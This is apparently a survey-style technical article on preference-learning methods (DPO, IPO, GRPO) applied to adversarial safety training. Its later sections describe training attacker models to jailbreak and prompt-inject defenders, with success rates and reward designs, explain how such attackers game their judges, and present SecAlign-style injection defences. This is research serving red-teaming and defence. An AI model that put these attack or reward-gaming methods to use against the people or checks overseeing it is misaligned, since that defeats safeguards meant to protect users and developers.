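A log-ratio of +2 means that the output is 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Because the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, a 200-token refusal reaches +2 if each token becomes just 1% more likely. The weight falls slowly as the preferred output gains on the rejected one. In the worked example, a gain by a factor of 148 (e⁵) lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. A smaller β makes the weight fall even more slowly, which is how β controls how far the policy moves.

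When Rafailov and colleagues left out DPO's weight on each pair, the model could degenerate. A drawback is that the weight is largest for pairs that the policy orders differently from the judge, and these include the judge's mistakes and any poisoned pairs.

### Offline and online DPO

In the original method, the reference model writes two outputs for each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the policy trains on the resulting fixed dataset, which makes this offline DPO. Developers often reuse public preference data, which usually came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the preferred outputs so that it better resembles the source of the data.

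A fixed set of preference pairs becomes outdated as the defender changes, because the pairs increasingly show mistakes it no longer makes and cannot show its new ones. Online DPO avoids this by sampling new outputs from the current policy at every step and having a judge compare them.

DPO can also fall between offline and online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one copy of the model to write outputs and trained a second copy on them, updating the first every s steps. Online DPO updates the first copy at every step (s = 1), and offline DPO never updates it. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each kind of task separately.

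| Training | Math500, accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training on outputs the model had recently generated affected results much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The outputs did not have to be very recent, since in mathematics the model scored 58.9% even when the copy that generated them was updated only every 100 steps. GRPO's lower win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, is weak evidence against it, because GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4 on a similar test, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

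None of these tasks had an adversary. A defender needs new attacks as well as new outputs to train on. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gets the new attacks by training an attacker alongside the defender, also with online DPO.

### IPO: stopping at a fixed margin

If the judge always prefers the same output of a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward margin between the two outputs grows, but it never reaches zero. The Bradley–Terry model then fits best when the margin is infinite. Safety data contains many such pairs, because a sensible judge will always prefer a refusal to working malware. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the risk as a policy with too little regularisation, which may end up always giving the same output.

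Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to prevent this. Instead of a reward, IPO maximises the probability that the judge prefers the policy's output to one from a fixed comparison policy, again with a KL penalty, now of strength τ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a completely one-sided pair cannot justify an unlimited departure from the reference model. The derivation does not need the Bradley–Terry model, and it leads to a squared loss on the same log-ratios v(y) as in the DPO margin:

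$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(v(y_w)-v(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the difference between the log-ratios is 5. In the worked example the difference is already 5, so IPO would stop there, while DPO would continue with a weight of 0.38. If the difference grew beyond 5, IPO would reduce it. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues found in a small synthetic experiment that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

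The fixed target has its own weakness, because it is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected output if the reference model favours that output by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, this happens when the reference model gives the rejected output more than 148 times the probability of the preferred one. If both outputs are 200 tokens long, the rejected one reaches that ratio when its tokens are on average about 2.5% more likely. A defender could therefore meet IPO's target exactly on every training pair and still be more likely to write the harmful reply than the refusal.

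### When the preferred output becomes less likely

In the last row of the DPO table, the log-ratio is −1 for the preferred output and −6 for the rejected one. The margin, loss and weight are the same as in the worked example, but the preferred output is 37% as likely as it was at the start. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between the log-ratios, so both can improve while the preferred output loses probability. That probability moves to other outputs, and the loss on that pair does not directly constrain which ones.

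Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it using a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with answers one token long. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

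This happens because a model has a vector for each token and favours tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as its internal state. Training on the pair moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which largely cancels out whatever the two have in common, such as negation. The remaining direction may match the vector for "Yes" better than the vector for "No".

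Longer outputs behave similarly. Razin and colleagues derived a score for predicting which pairs cause the problem. For each output in a pair, they sum the model's internal states over its tokens. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred output's sum. The more similar the model's representations of the two outputs, the higher the score.

This matters for teaching refusals. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop and worked better than the usual remedy of adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred output.

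For a defender, then, a pair of one refusal and one harmful answer is safer training data than two refusals when the judge only slightly prefers one. It also makes sense to track the probability of the preferred outputs during training, since neither the loss nor the margin reveals the problem. Sampling new outputs should also help, because if harmful replies become more common, some will appear in new pairs and the judge can reject them.

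### GRPO as a comparison of pairs

Suppose GRPO samples only two outputs, one good and one bad, and the judge scores them 1 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Writing s₊ and s₋ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the first steps of the two methods are

$$\text{GRPO: }\ \tfrac12\,(s_+-s_-),\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta\,\Lambda(-m)\,(s_+-s_-).$$

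Both raise the good output and lower the bad one along the same direction, and only the multiplier differs.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) extend this to groups of any size in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, assuming pass-or-fail scores and no KL penalty. They argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad outputs within a group, and that estimating the average score accurately matters much less. If so, groups of two should work nearly as well as large ones.

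They tested this on mathematics with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training with groups of two achieved 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the outputs and 21% of the training time. The results for individual tests varied more. On AIME 2025, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 tries when trained with groups of two, and 56.4% with groups of 16. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored 4.6 points higher with groups of two than with groups of 16.

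Small groups change the relative weight of inputs. If the success rate is p, a pair contains one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p). Such a mixed pair has a multiplier of ½, so the average multiplier is p(1 − p). This is the same weighting as in Dr. GRPO, and it gives less emphasis to very hard inputs than ordinary GRPO does. At a success rate of 4%, only 7.7% of pairs are mixed and provide a training signal. Dividing 16 outputs into eight pairs still gives a 47% chance of at least one mixed pair, compared with a 48% chance that a single group of 16 is mixed.

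Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of outputs, small groups are no less likely than large ones to find a success on a hard problem. The proof assumes that the success rate never falls below its starting value. That assumption is reasonable in mathematics, but an attacker's success rate can easily fall if the defender is learning too.

A theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) states the relation more exactly. It gives the same GRPO step as Bay and Yearick, which is the group's standard deviation times the contrast between successes and failures. The contrast here is the average of s₊ − s₋ over every pair of one success and one failure. The DPO gradient uses the same differences, each weighted by βΛ(−m). The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, at least one success and one failure in the group, no clipping, and updates that treat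 each output as a whole instead of averaging over its tokens. Li and colleagues show that the pairwise form also holds with clipping.

Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimisation. This holds for a single pair but not necessarily for a whole batch, because the batch update is a weighted sum over pairs, and changing the pairs' weights can change its direction. Their experiments also show that the methods are not interchangeable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent that uses search and other tools. Plain DPO on whole attempts, with each pair taken from the best and worst of four, scored 21.3% on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 30.0% on AIME 2024. A version of GRPO for agents scored 33.1% and 40.0%. DPO overtook it only after they added comparisons between individual steps.

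*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a formal reason to distinguish DPO from GRPO. Its algorithm either reduces a training objective to a standard form or produces a counterexample showing that this is impossible. Ten of 33 methods, including DPO, share one standard form, and IPO has a different one. GRPO has no standard form because the weight it gives a pair of responses depends on the other responses in the group.

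The advantages GRPO gives two outputs depend on the rest of their group. Suppose two outputs in a group of four score 0.6 and 0.4. If the other two both score 0.5, the advantages are +1.41 and −1.41. If the others score 1 and 0, the advantages shrink to +0.28 and −0.28. If the others both score 0.9, the advantages become −0.47 and −1.41, so GRPO makes even the better output of the pair less likely. DPO, given only that pair, would make the same update in all three cases.

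The formal results are therefore compatible. GRPO with pass-or-fail scores is built from the same comparisons as DPO, but it weights them differently.

### Differences in practice

GRPO trains on outputs the policy has just generated, whereas DPO can use outputs from any source. This difference matters most when an attacker never succeeds. The attacker then learns nothing from GRPO, but DPO could pair one of its failures with a successful attack by a person or another model. Paulus and colleagues use this flexibility more modestly, by sampling training outputs from a running average of the model's recent weights, which they found considerably more stable than sampling from the current model.

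DPO loses this advantage when it builds pairs only from the policy's own outputs. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics training, the policy's answers to roughly half the problems in each batch were all correct or all incorrect, so DPO had to skip those problems.

The weights also depend on different things. In DPO, a pair's weight falls as the policy comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does. GRPO's weight depends on the current group's scores, so it stays high while those scores remain mixed, and a separate KL penalty has to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) combines the two methods by adding a DPO-style term to GRPO for pairs within each group whose scores differ enough. In three models trained on school-level mathematics, results hardly changed on the test set that matched the training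 data but mostly improved on harder tests, for example from 3.7% to 5.8% on AIME 2025 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Yari and Koto's claim that GRPO throws away the ranking within a group seems too strong, because the advantages are rescaled scores and keep the ranking. The new element in AMIR-GRPO is more likely the weight, which depends on how well the policy already separates each pair.

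DPO only requires the judge to compare two replies, not to score each one. Paulus and colleagues argue that models are better at judging which of two replies is safer than at giving numerical safety scores, which are hard to verify and inconsistent across contexts, and therefore easy to exploit. But a comparison doesn't measure absolute quality. If both replies are harmful, a judge that must choose still produces a preference pair, and DPO raises the probability of the less harmful reply relative to the other. Comparing every pair also takes many more judge calls in large groups. Eight outputs take 8 calls to score but 28 to compare.

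Offline DPO needs the least compute, because it generates nothing during training and the reference model's probabilities can be computed once and stored. Online DPO needs at least two outputs and one comparison per input. If it picks the best and worst of a large group, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for general instructions, it generates as much text as GRPO. The semi-online version saves time because many machines can generate outputs in parallel without waiting for the latest weights. Smaller groups can also shorten GRPO training. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.4 hours to train with groups of two and 9.3 hours with groups of 16.

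## Training an attacker with GRPO

An attacker trained with GRPO takes a goal as input and writes messages to another model, the defender. The defender's weights stay frozen, so it is a fixed part of the attacker's environment. Training needs only the defender's replies, so developers can train an attacker against a model whose weights they do not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their framework, AdvGRPO, can also train the defender, but its attacker-only stage can be run by itself.

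### What the attacker sees and what the judge scores

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, describe the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a series of choices. If x₀ is the goal, xₜ the attacker's t-th message and yₜ the defender's reply, then before turn t the attacker sees

$$s_t=(x_0,x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y_{t-1}).$$

The judge gives each reply yₜ a score rₜ, and the attacker is trained to maximize the sum of these scores. Park and colleagues use scores from −1 to 1, with −1 for an attacker that refuses to write an attack. In a one-turn attack, the attacker receives only the goal and its standing instructions.

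In prompt injection, the attacker receives more input. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives it the user's request, the document the defender will read and the task to inject. The attacker then writes the text to plant in the document. The reward is 1 if the defender carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise.

A reward like this is sparse, because an attack that nearly worked scores the same as one that failed completely. The problem is worse for injections than for jailbreaks. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a model can become gradually more compliant with a jailbreak, whereas an injection often has to make an agent call one particular tool with the right arguments. Against a strong defender, most groups contain only failures and give GRPO no learning signal.

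Yin and colleagues tested GRPO attackers on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained with DPO to resist injection. An attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. They found that it soon produced little besides the few injections that had already worked, so it stopped finding new ones. To fix this, they added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The bonus applies only when entropy drops below a threshold and is larger while successes are rare. They also multiplied the advantage of rare successes by up to about five. The bonus alone raised the success rate to 57%, the multiplier alone to 9%, and the two together to 87%.

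The multiplier probably helps by offsetting the bias that Yang and colleagues proved, which gives very rare successes too little credit. Yin and colleagues say it helps because failures otherwise outweigh the few successes, but that cannot be quite right, since the advantages in a mixed group add up to zero.

Another remedy is to start with easier targets. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the target on harmful data to make three weakened copies, then trained the attacker against them one at a time, starting with the weakest. The trained attacker succeeded on 62% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o. RL-Hammer (2025) trains against a defended and an undefended model at the same time. In Yin and colleagues' tests, its attack success rate averaged 48% on Meta-SecAlign-8B, far better than plain GRPO but well below their own method. They suspect that the two targets give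 conflicting signals.

Chen and colleagues make the reward denser by having a second language model estimate the probability that each new attempt is more effective than the best attack found so far. They include this probability in the reward, so attempts can score differently even when all of them fail. A 1.5-billion-parameter attacker trained this way had a 58% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. Against GPT-5-nano its success rate was only 11.5%, though no template exceeded 1.6%. When every attempt in a group fails, the second model's estimates account for almost all the variation in reward, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies even small differences. The risk is that the attacker then learns to produce attacks that the second model rates highly, whether or not they work. Chen and colleagues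 therefore adjust the weight of the estimates during training so that they do not dominate the reward once real successes appear.

### AdvGRPO's separate rewards

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing reward by having GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, rate each reply from 0 to 10 on three scales: how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

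$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

A reply rated 8 on every scale earns a reward of 0.64. An equally harmful and detailed reply rated 1 for matching the goal earns 0.08, because the match rating multiplies everything else. A low harm rating lowers the reward less. A reply rated 10 for match and 10 for detail earns 0.5 even if the judge rates it harmless.

This reward doesn't directly measure the attacker's writing, so a second reward scores the message. It has the same form, f(k + h)/200, where f is faithfulness to the goal, k is how well the message follows the assigned strategy and h is coherence. It has half the weight of the attack reward and can vary even when every attack fails. GDPO normalises the two rewards separately before adding them.

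Attackers that reason before they answer need a third reward, because they often refuse partway through their reasoning or write so much of it that they drift from the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the reasoning for commitment to the task, conciseness and faithfulness to the goal, and multiply the other two scores by the commitment score. In a run with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the reasoning score stayed near zero for about ten steps and then rose quickly.

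### From one turn to several

AdvGRPO first trains the attacker on single messages, sampling a group of eight for each goal. It then trains the resulting model on multi-turn attacks, with four conversations per goal and up to three turns in each. A conversation ends early if the attack reward exceeds 0.9. When multi-turn training begins, the attacker has stopped refusing and can write a plausible attack, so this stage can focus on teaching it to respond to the defender.

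Ordinary GRPO would give a conversation of several turns a single score, which doesn't show which messages worked. Suppose the two replies score 0.8 and 0.1 in one conversation, and 0.1 and 0.8 in another. Both conversations total 0.9, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, even though each contained a strong message and a weak one. AdvGRPO treats each turn as a separate example with its own attack reward, which gives the two strong messages an advantage of +1 and the two weak ones −1.

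Bullwinkel and colleagues call this proper credit assignment, but it can penalise useful opening messages. An opening that gets a harmless reply scores low even if it makes the next message succeed, and because all turns on a goal share one group, training then makes the attacker less likely to write that opening. The reward for the attacker's writing may offset some of this, since in multi-turn training it is based on the messages as a series, including how they build on one another.

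Park and colleagues handle preparation explicitly. For each turn they compute an immediate credit I, from the score of that reply, and a future credit F, from the total of the scores still to come. They normalise each against the same turn in the other conversations, then combine them:

$$A_{i,t}=w^I_t I_{i,t}+w^F_t F_{i,t}.$$

Each message gets credit for the later success it makes possible, but not for earlier success. Across four target models and three benchmarks, two ways of setting the weights gave average success rates of 98.3% and 97.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. The small difference between the two suggests that giving each turn separate credit matters more than the exact weights.

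That earlier method, *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also uses GRPO, but its attacker writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies, and the reward depends only on the defender's last reply. This open-loop approach greatly reduces the number of possibilities to explore. It also prevents a polite deflection early in the conversation from steering the attacker towards harmless topics. However, the attacker cannot adjust when the defender does something unexpected. Feng and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, and the GRPO version outperformed it.

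### Results against GPT-4.1

The table shows the percentage of goals on which each attacker succeeded, for a held-out quarter of AdvBench and the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench. A HarmBench classifier judged these results, whereas GPT-4.1 was the judge during training, so the gains cannot come only from quirks of GPT-4.1's judging.

| Attacker | Training | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
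| Qwen2.5-7B, several turns | None | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several turns | AdvGRPO | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | None | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | AdvGRPO | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | None | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | Refusals removed | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | AdvGRPO | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | SEMA | 92.5 | 84.5 |
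| Qwen3.5-9B, one turn with reasoning | None | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one turn with reasoning | AdvGRPO | 79.1 | 71.0 |

Against GPT-4.1, SEMA leads by about three goals on AdvBench and AdvGRPO leads by 13 on HarmBench, so neither method is clearly stronger. The comparison is uneven, however, because AdvGRPO's training included GPT-4.1, while Feng and colleagues trained SEMA's attackers against Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters.

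Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, to see whether refusal was the only obstacle to a successful attack. In multi-turn attacks, these models succeeded on between 11% and 55% of goals. Removing refusals made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model a slightly worse attacker than it had been with its refusals intact, when it reached about 60%. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but insufficient, though the Qwen result makes it doubtful that this was necessary for that model. Refusal probably was the main obstacle for the reasoning model, which almost never succeeded before training.

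### How far the skill carries over

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker against three models it had not been trained against, to check whether it had learned only the peculiarities of GPT-4.1.

| Defender | AdvGRPO, AdvBench | SEMA, AdvBench | AdvGRPO, HarmBench | SEMA, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8 | 93.3 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 79.5 |
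| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3 | 96.6 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

The attacker did about as well against the three new defenders as it had against GPT-4.1, so much of what it learned was not specific to one defender. Single-turn attacks carried over less well, at 61% to 78%. But the new defenders are all small and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacker would do against the strongest current models.

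Both methods used AdvBench goals in training, so HarmBench is the better test of unfamiliar goals. AdvGRPO's average success rate fell from 91% on AdvBench to 86% on HarmBench, and SEMA's fell from 94% to 76%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that SEMA overfits to strategies that suit the training goals because it writes every message in advance. This is plausible, but the attackers also differed in their rewards and in the defender they trained against, and no experiment separates these causes.

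Injection attackers can also generalise. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, and the average of 87% covers that dataset and 12 new ones. Adding 200 examples from two other datasets raised the average to 99%.

AdvBench and HarmBench goals are still fairly similar. Most attackers learn from a content-safety classifier, so they practise only on the harms it detects. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) took on a harder problem. They wanted an attacker that could take any goal described in ordinary language, including one for which no good automatic test existed during training.

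A large model expanded each description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging replies. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained with GRPO on 15 goals, most of which involved kinds of offensive content. Its reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no extractable attack. The six goals held back for testing were mostly about code, such as getting a model to write malware or import software packages that do not exist.

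On the training goals, the model with the best validation score succeeded 85% of the time, up from 33.9% before training. On the six new goals, its success rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%. Another version, trained against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen target, reached 37.8%. Training therefore helped with new kinds of goal, but much less than with the goals used in training.

The gap may look larger than it is, because the two tests measured success differently. Another model scored the training goals against a rubric, while fixed programs checked the new ones. The automatic expansion had changed some of the new goals so much that the programs no longer matched the task, and every attacker scored zero on them. But there were also signs of real overfitting, since success on some of the new goals peaked early in training while success on the training goals kept rising.

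### How an attacker games the reward

GRPO reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, including unwanted behaviour such as drift, in which the conversation moves from the harmful goal to a related harmless topic. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a conversation about breaking into a computer ends in a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The defender answers, so a judge that only checks for refusals would record a success. This is why SEMA and AdvGRPO multiply the reward by how well the reply matches the goal. Guo and colleagues use a separate classifier, and an attack that does not match its goal receives no reward in the early stage of training.

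An attacker may also answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found was common in multi-turn training. They look for signs such as code blocks, headings and numbered lists, and set the reward for the attacker's message to zero when they find them. This crude check also penalises genuine attacks that contain a list and misses answers written in plain paragraphs. It doesn't change the separate attack reward, so the attacker can still earn that reward if the defender repeats the material.

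Mistakes by the judge are harder to catch, and they matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If 40% of attacks really succeed, fewer than 2% of the rewarded attacks are failures, but if only 1% succeed, about half of the rewarded attacks are failures.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's mistakes a policy learns to exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with the verdict of another model, the judge, as the only reward. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single bracket, as correct. The researchers first planted 14 such patterns in the policy at different rates. For each pattern, they then multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest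 product took over first, while the pattern the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a false success is often the only rewarded output in its group, which gives it an advantage of 2.65 in a group of eight. If six of the eight outputs are rewarded, each gets an advantage of only 0.58. The experiment did not involve attacks, but an attacker facing a strong defender is in the same position as a policy on hard problems, because few of its attempts succeed.

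The reward curve can look excellent while a model is exploiting a flawed checker. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of outputs the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct outputs fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half the outputs already exploited the checker at the start, so the experiment shows how quickly GRPO amplifies an existing exploit but does not show how it finds one.

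Judging attacks by many different criteria may reduce gaming. Padmakumar and colleagues saw no significant gaming with their varied goals and rubrics. When they had earlier trained an attacker on one goal, with a single program as the judge, they saw more gaming and simpler attacks.

### Checking whether the wins are real

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that screen requests and replies, in a financial-services application. Each round used 12 attacks on each of four goals, and the update resembles GRPO. They reviewed early results by hand and found that the reward had overstated the number of real breaches. Some apparent breaches came from guardrails that were offline or let everything through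 after an error, and others from refusals that the judge had misclassified.

Some of their safeguards are simple. If the reply is empty or the verdict is unreadable, the attack gets no reward and the trainer removes it from the update. They also add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. In the earlier example, where two of eight failed attacks scored 0.02, this reduces the advantage of those two from 1.73 to 0.14, so noise in the judge's scores has much less influence.

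Liu, Kemik and colleagues' first main check is used in tests of a detector for personal data. The attacker receives a specific detail, such as a phone number, and must include it in a text in a form that the detector misses. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector is right to find nothing, but a naive reward would still count this as a win. The researchers compared ways of verifying that the detail is present. On 800 attacker-written cases, a specialised decision model called Jev averaged 97.3% accuracy over present and absent details, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 96.8%. A system that transcribed an image of the text and searched for the detail averaged 88.0%. It missed 19% of the details that were present, so it would have denied the attacker reward for valid attacks.

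The second check is whether a reply broke the policy that the attacker was targeting. A judge may wrongly count a different fault, such as a leaked email address, as a win for the attacker. Liu, Kemik and colleagues picked out 274 wins where Opus 4.8's written explanation suggested this error. One author reviewed them and found that all were false.

When given the policy's text, Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins (81%). This partly reflects Jev's general strictness, since it also rejected about a third of all the wins that Opus had credited in a much larger set of records. But the higher rejection rate on the false wins suggests that Jev could identify many of them. Training another small model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. That is limited evidence of accuracy, because Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too, and Liu, Kemik and colleagues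 did not test it on the 274 false wins. They also did not choose those cases at random, so the total cannot show how common such errors are. They have not yet trained an attacker with either model as its judge.

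## Using DPO to resist prompt injection

Developers can train a defender without an attacker model if they have another source of attacks. Prompt injections are easy to produce because almost any instruction works as a practice attack when placed where only data should be. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) turns an ordinary instruction-following dataset into preference pairs this way, then trains models on them with DPO. Much later work on injection builds on SecAlign or uses it as a baseline.

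### Building the pairs

SecAlign assumes that the application marks which part of a prompt is the trusted instruction and which part is untrusted data. Each training pair combines two examples from the dataset. Suppose one example asks for a Python function, with data describing the task (checking whether a number is prime), and another asks whether dinosaurs exist. SecAlign adds the dinosaur question to the end of the first example's data, which gives:

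- **Input:** the request for a Python function, with data that describes the prime-number task and then asks about dinosaurs.
- **Preferred answer:** the Python function.
- **Rejected answer:** a statement that dinosaurs are extinct.

Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or label replies. The preferred answer follows the instruction and treats everything in the data as data. This rule is exact, whereas human annotators often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. In about 90% of the pairs, the planted instruction simply follows the data. In the rest, the surrounding text also imitates the end of the task.

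Chen and colleagues generated all the attacks for SecAlign before training began, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Red keeps producing new ones as the defender improves. SecAlign therefore takes little compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took about two hours on four GPUs, with low-rank adapters that changed less than 0.5% of the weights.

### What the rejected answer adds

An earlier defence called StruQ used similar attacked inputs but trained only on the correct answer, with the ordinary fine-tuning loss −log π(y_w | x). This would be nearly enough for an image classifier with ten labels, since raising the probability of the right label lowers the total probability of the other nine. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, so making one more likely has little effect on any other particular reply, including the answer to the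 planted question.

DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140, while SecAlign, which uses DPO, reduced it to about −300 without making the preferred answers less likely. These results show that the loss works as intended, but they don't measure security, because an attacker succeeds with any reply that obeys the planted instruction, not just the rejected answer in the training data.

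SecAlign avoided the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found, perhaps because a Python function and a remark about dinosaurs have little in common.

### The original results

In 2024, SecAlign performed far better than earlier defences. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack that used the model's weights to optimise the planted text. SecAlign's training included no attacks of this kind.

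| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Handwritten attacks succeeded more than half the time against the undefended models and never against SecAlign. The defence also carried over to InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can make a model call a harmful tool, where it cut the attack success rate against the Llama model from 75.9% to 0%. General usefulness barely changed, although two models lost two or three points on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

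DPO was more convenient than essential. When Chen and colleagues tried other preference-learning methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 9% of optimised attacks succeeded with KTO, compared with 15% with DPO, but training with KTO took five times as long.

The main test was narrow, however. It used 208 tasks, and the planted instruction always asked for the same short phrase. An attack counted as successful only if the reply began with that phrase, so a model that did the user's task first and then obeyed the attacker would have passed. On SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 tasks that each have their own planted instruction, the ASR also varied with the instruction's position. It was 6.5% for instructions at the end of the data, where SecAlign's training had put them, and 11.0% for those at the start.

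### Meta-SecAlign and attackers trained to beat it

In 2025, four of the same researchers released Meta-SecAlign, which includes a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3. According to *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026), Meta-SecAlign's two main changes are to vary the position of the planted instruction within the data, so that the model cannot rely on position, and to use the model's own answers, so that training changes its usual style less.

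Meta-SecAlign does well against fixed attacks on agents. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, found that Meta-SecAlign reduced the ASR on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 36.2% to 63.9%. On an email benchmark, however, the ASR rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. The user had only asked for a summary, but Meta-SecAlign called tools in about 30% of its replies, sometimes with details supplied by the attacker.

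Attackers trained against the defence do much better. Yin and colleagues' GRPO attacker, described in the previous section, had an average success rate of 87% against the 8-billion-parameter version. Shilov and colleagues trained several attackers with GRPO, each against a different model, then ran every attacker against every model. The table shows their success rates on InjecAgent goals that the attackers had not seen in training.

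| Source of the attacks | Undefended Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 16% | 5% |
| Attacker trained on the undefended model | 99% | 4% |
| Attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-70B | 99% | 82% |

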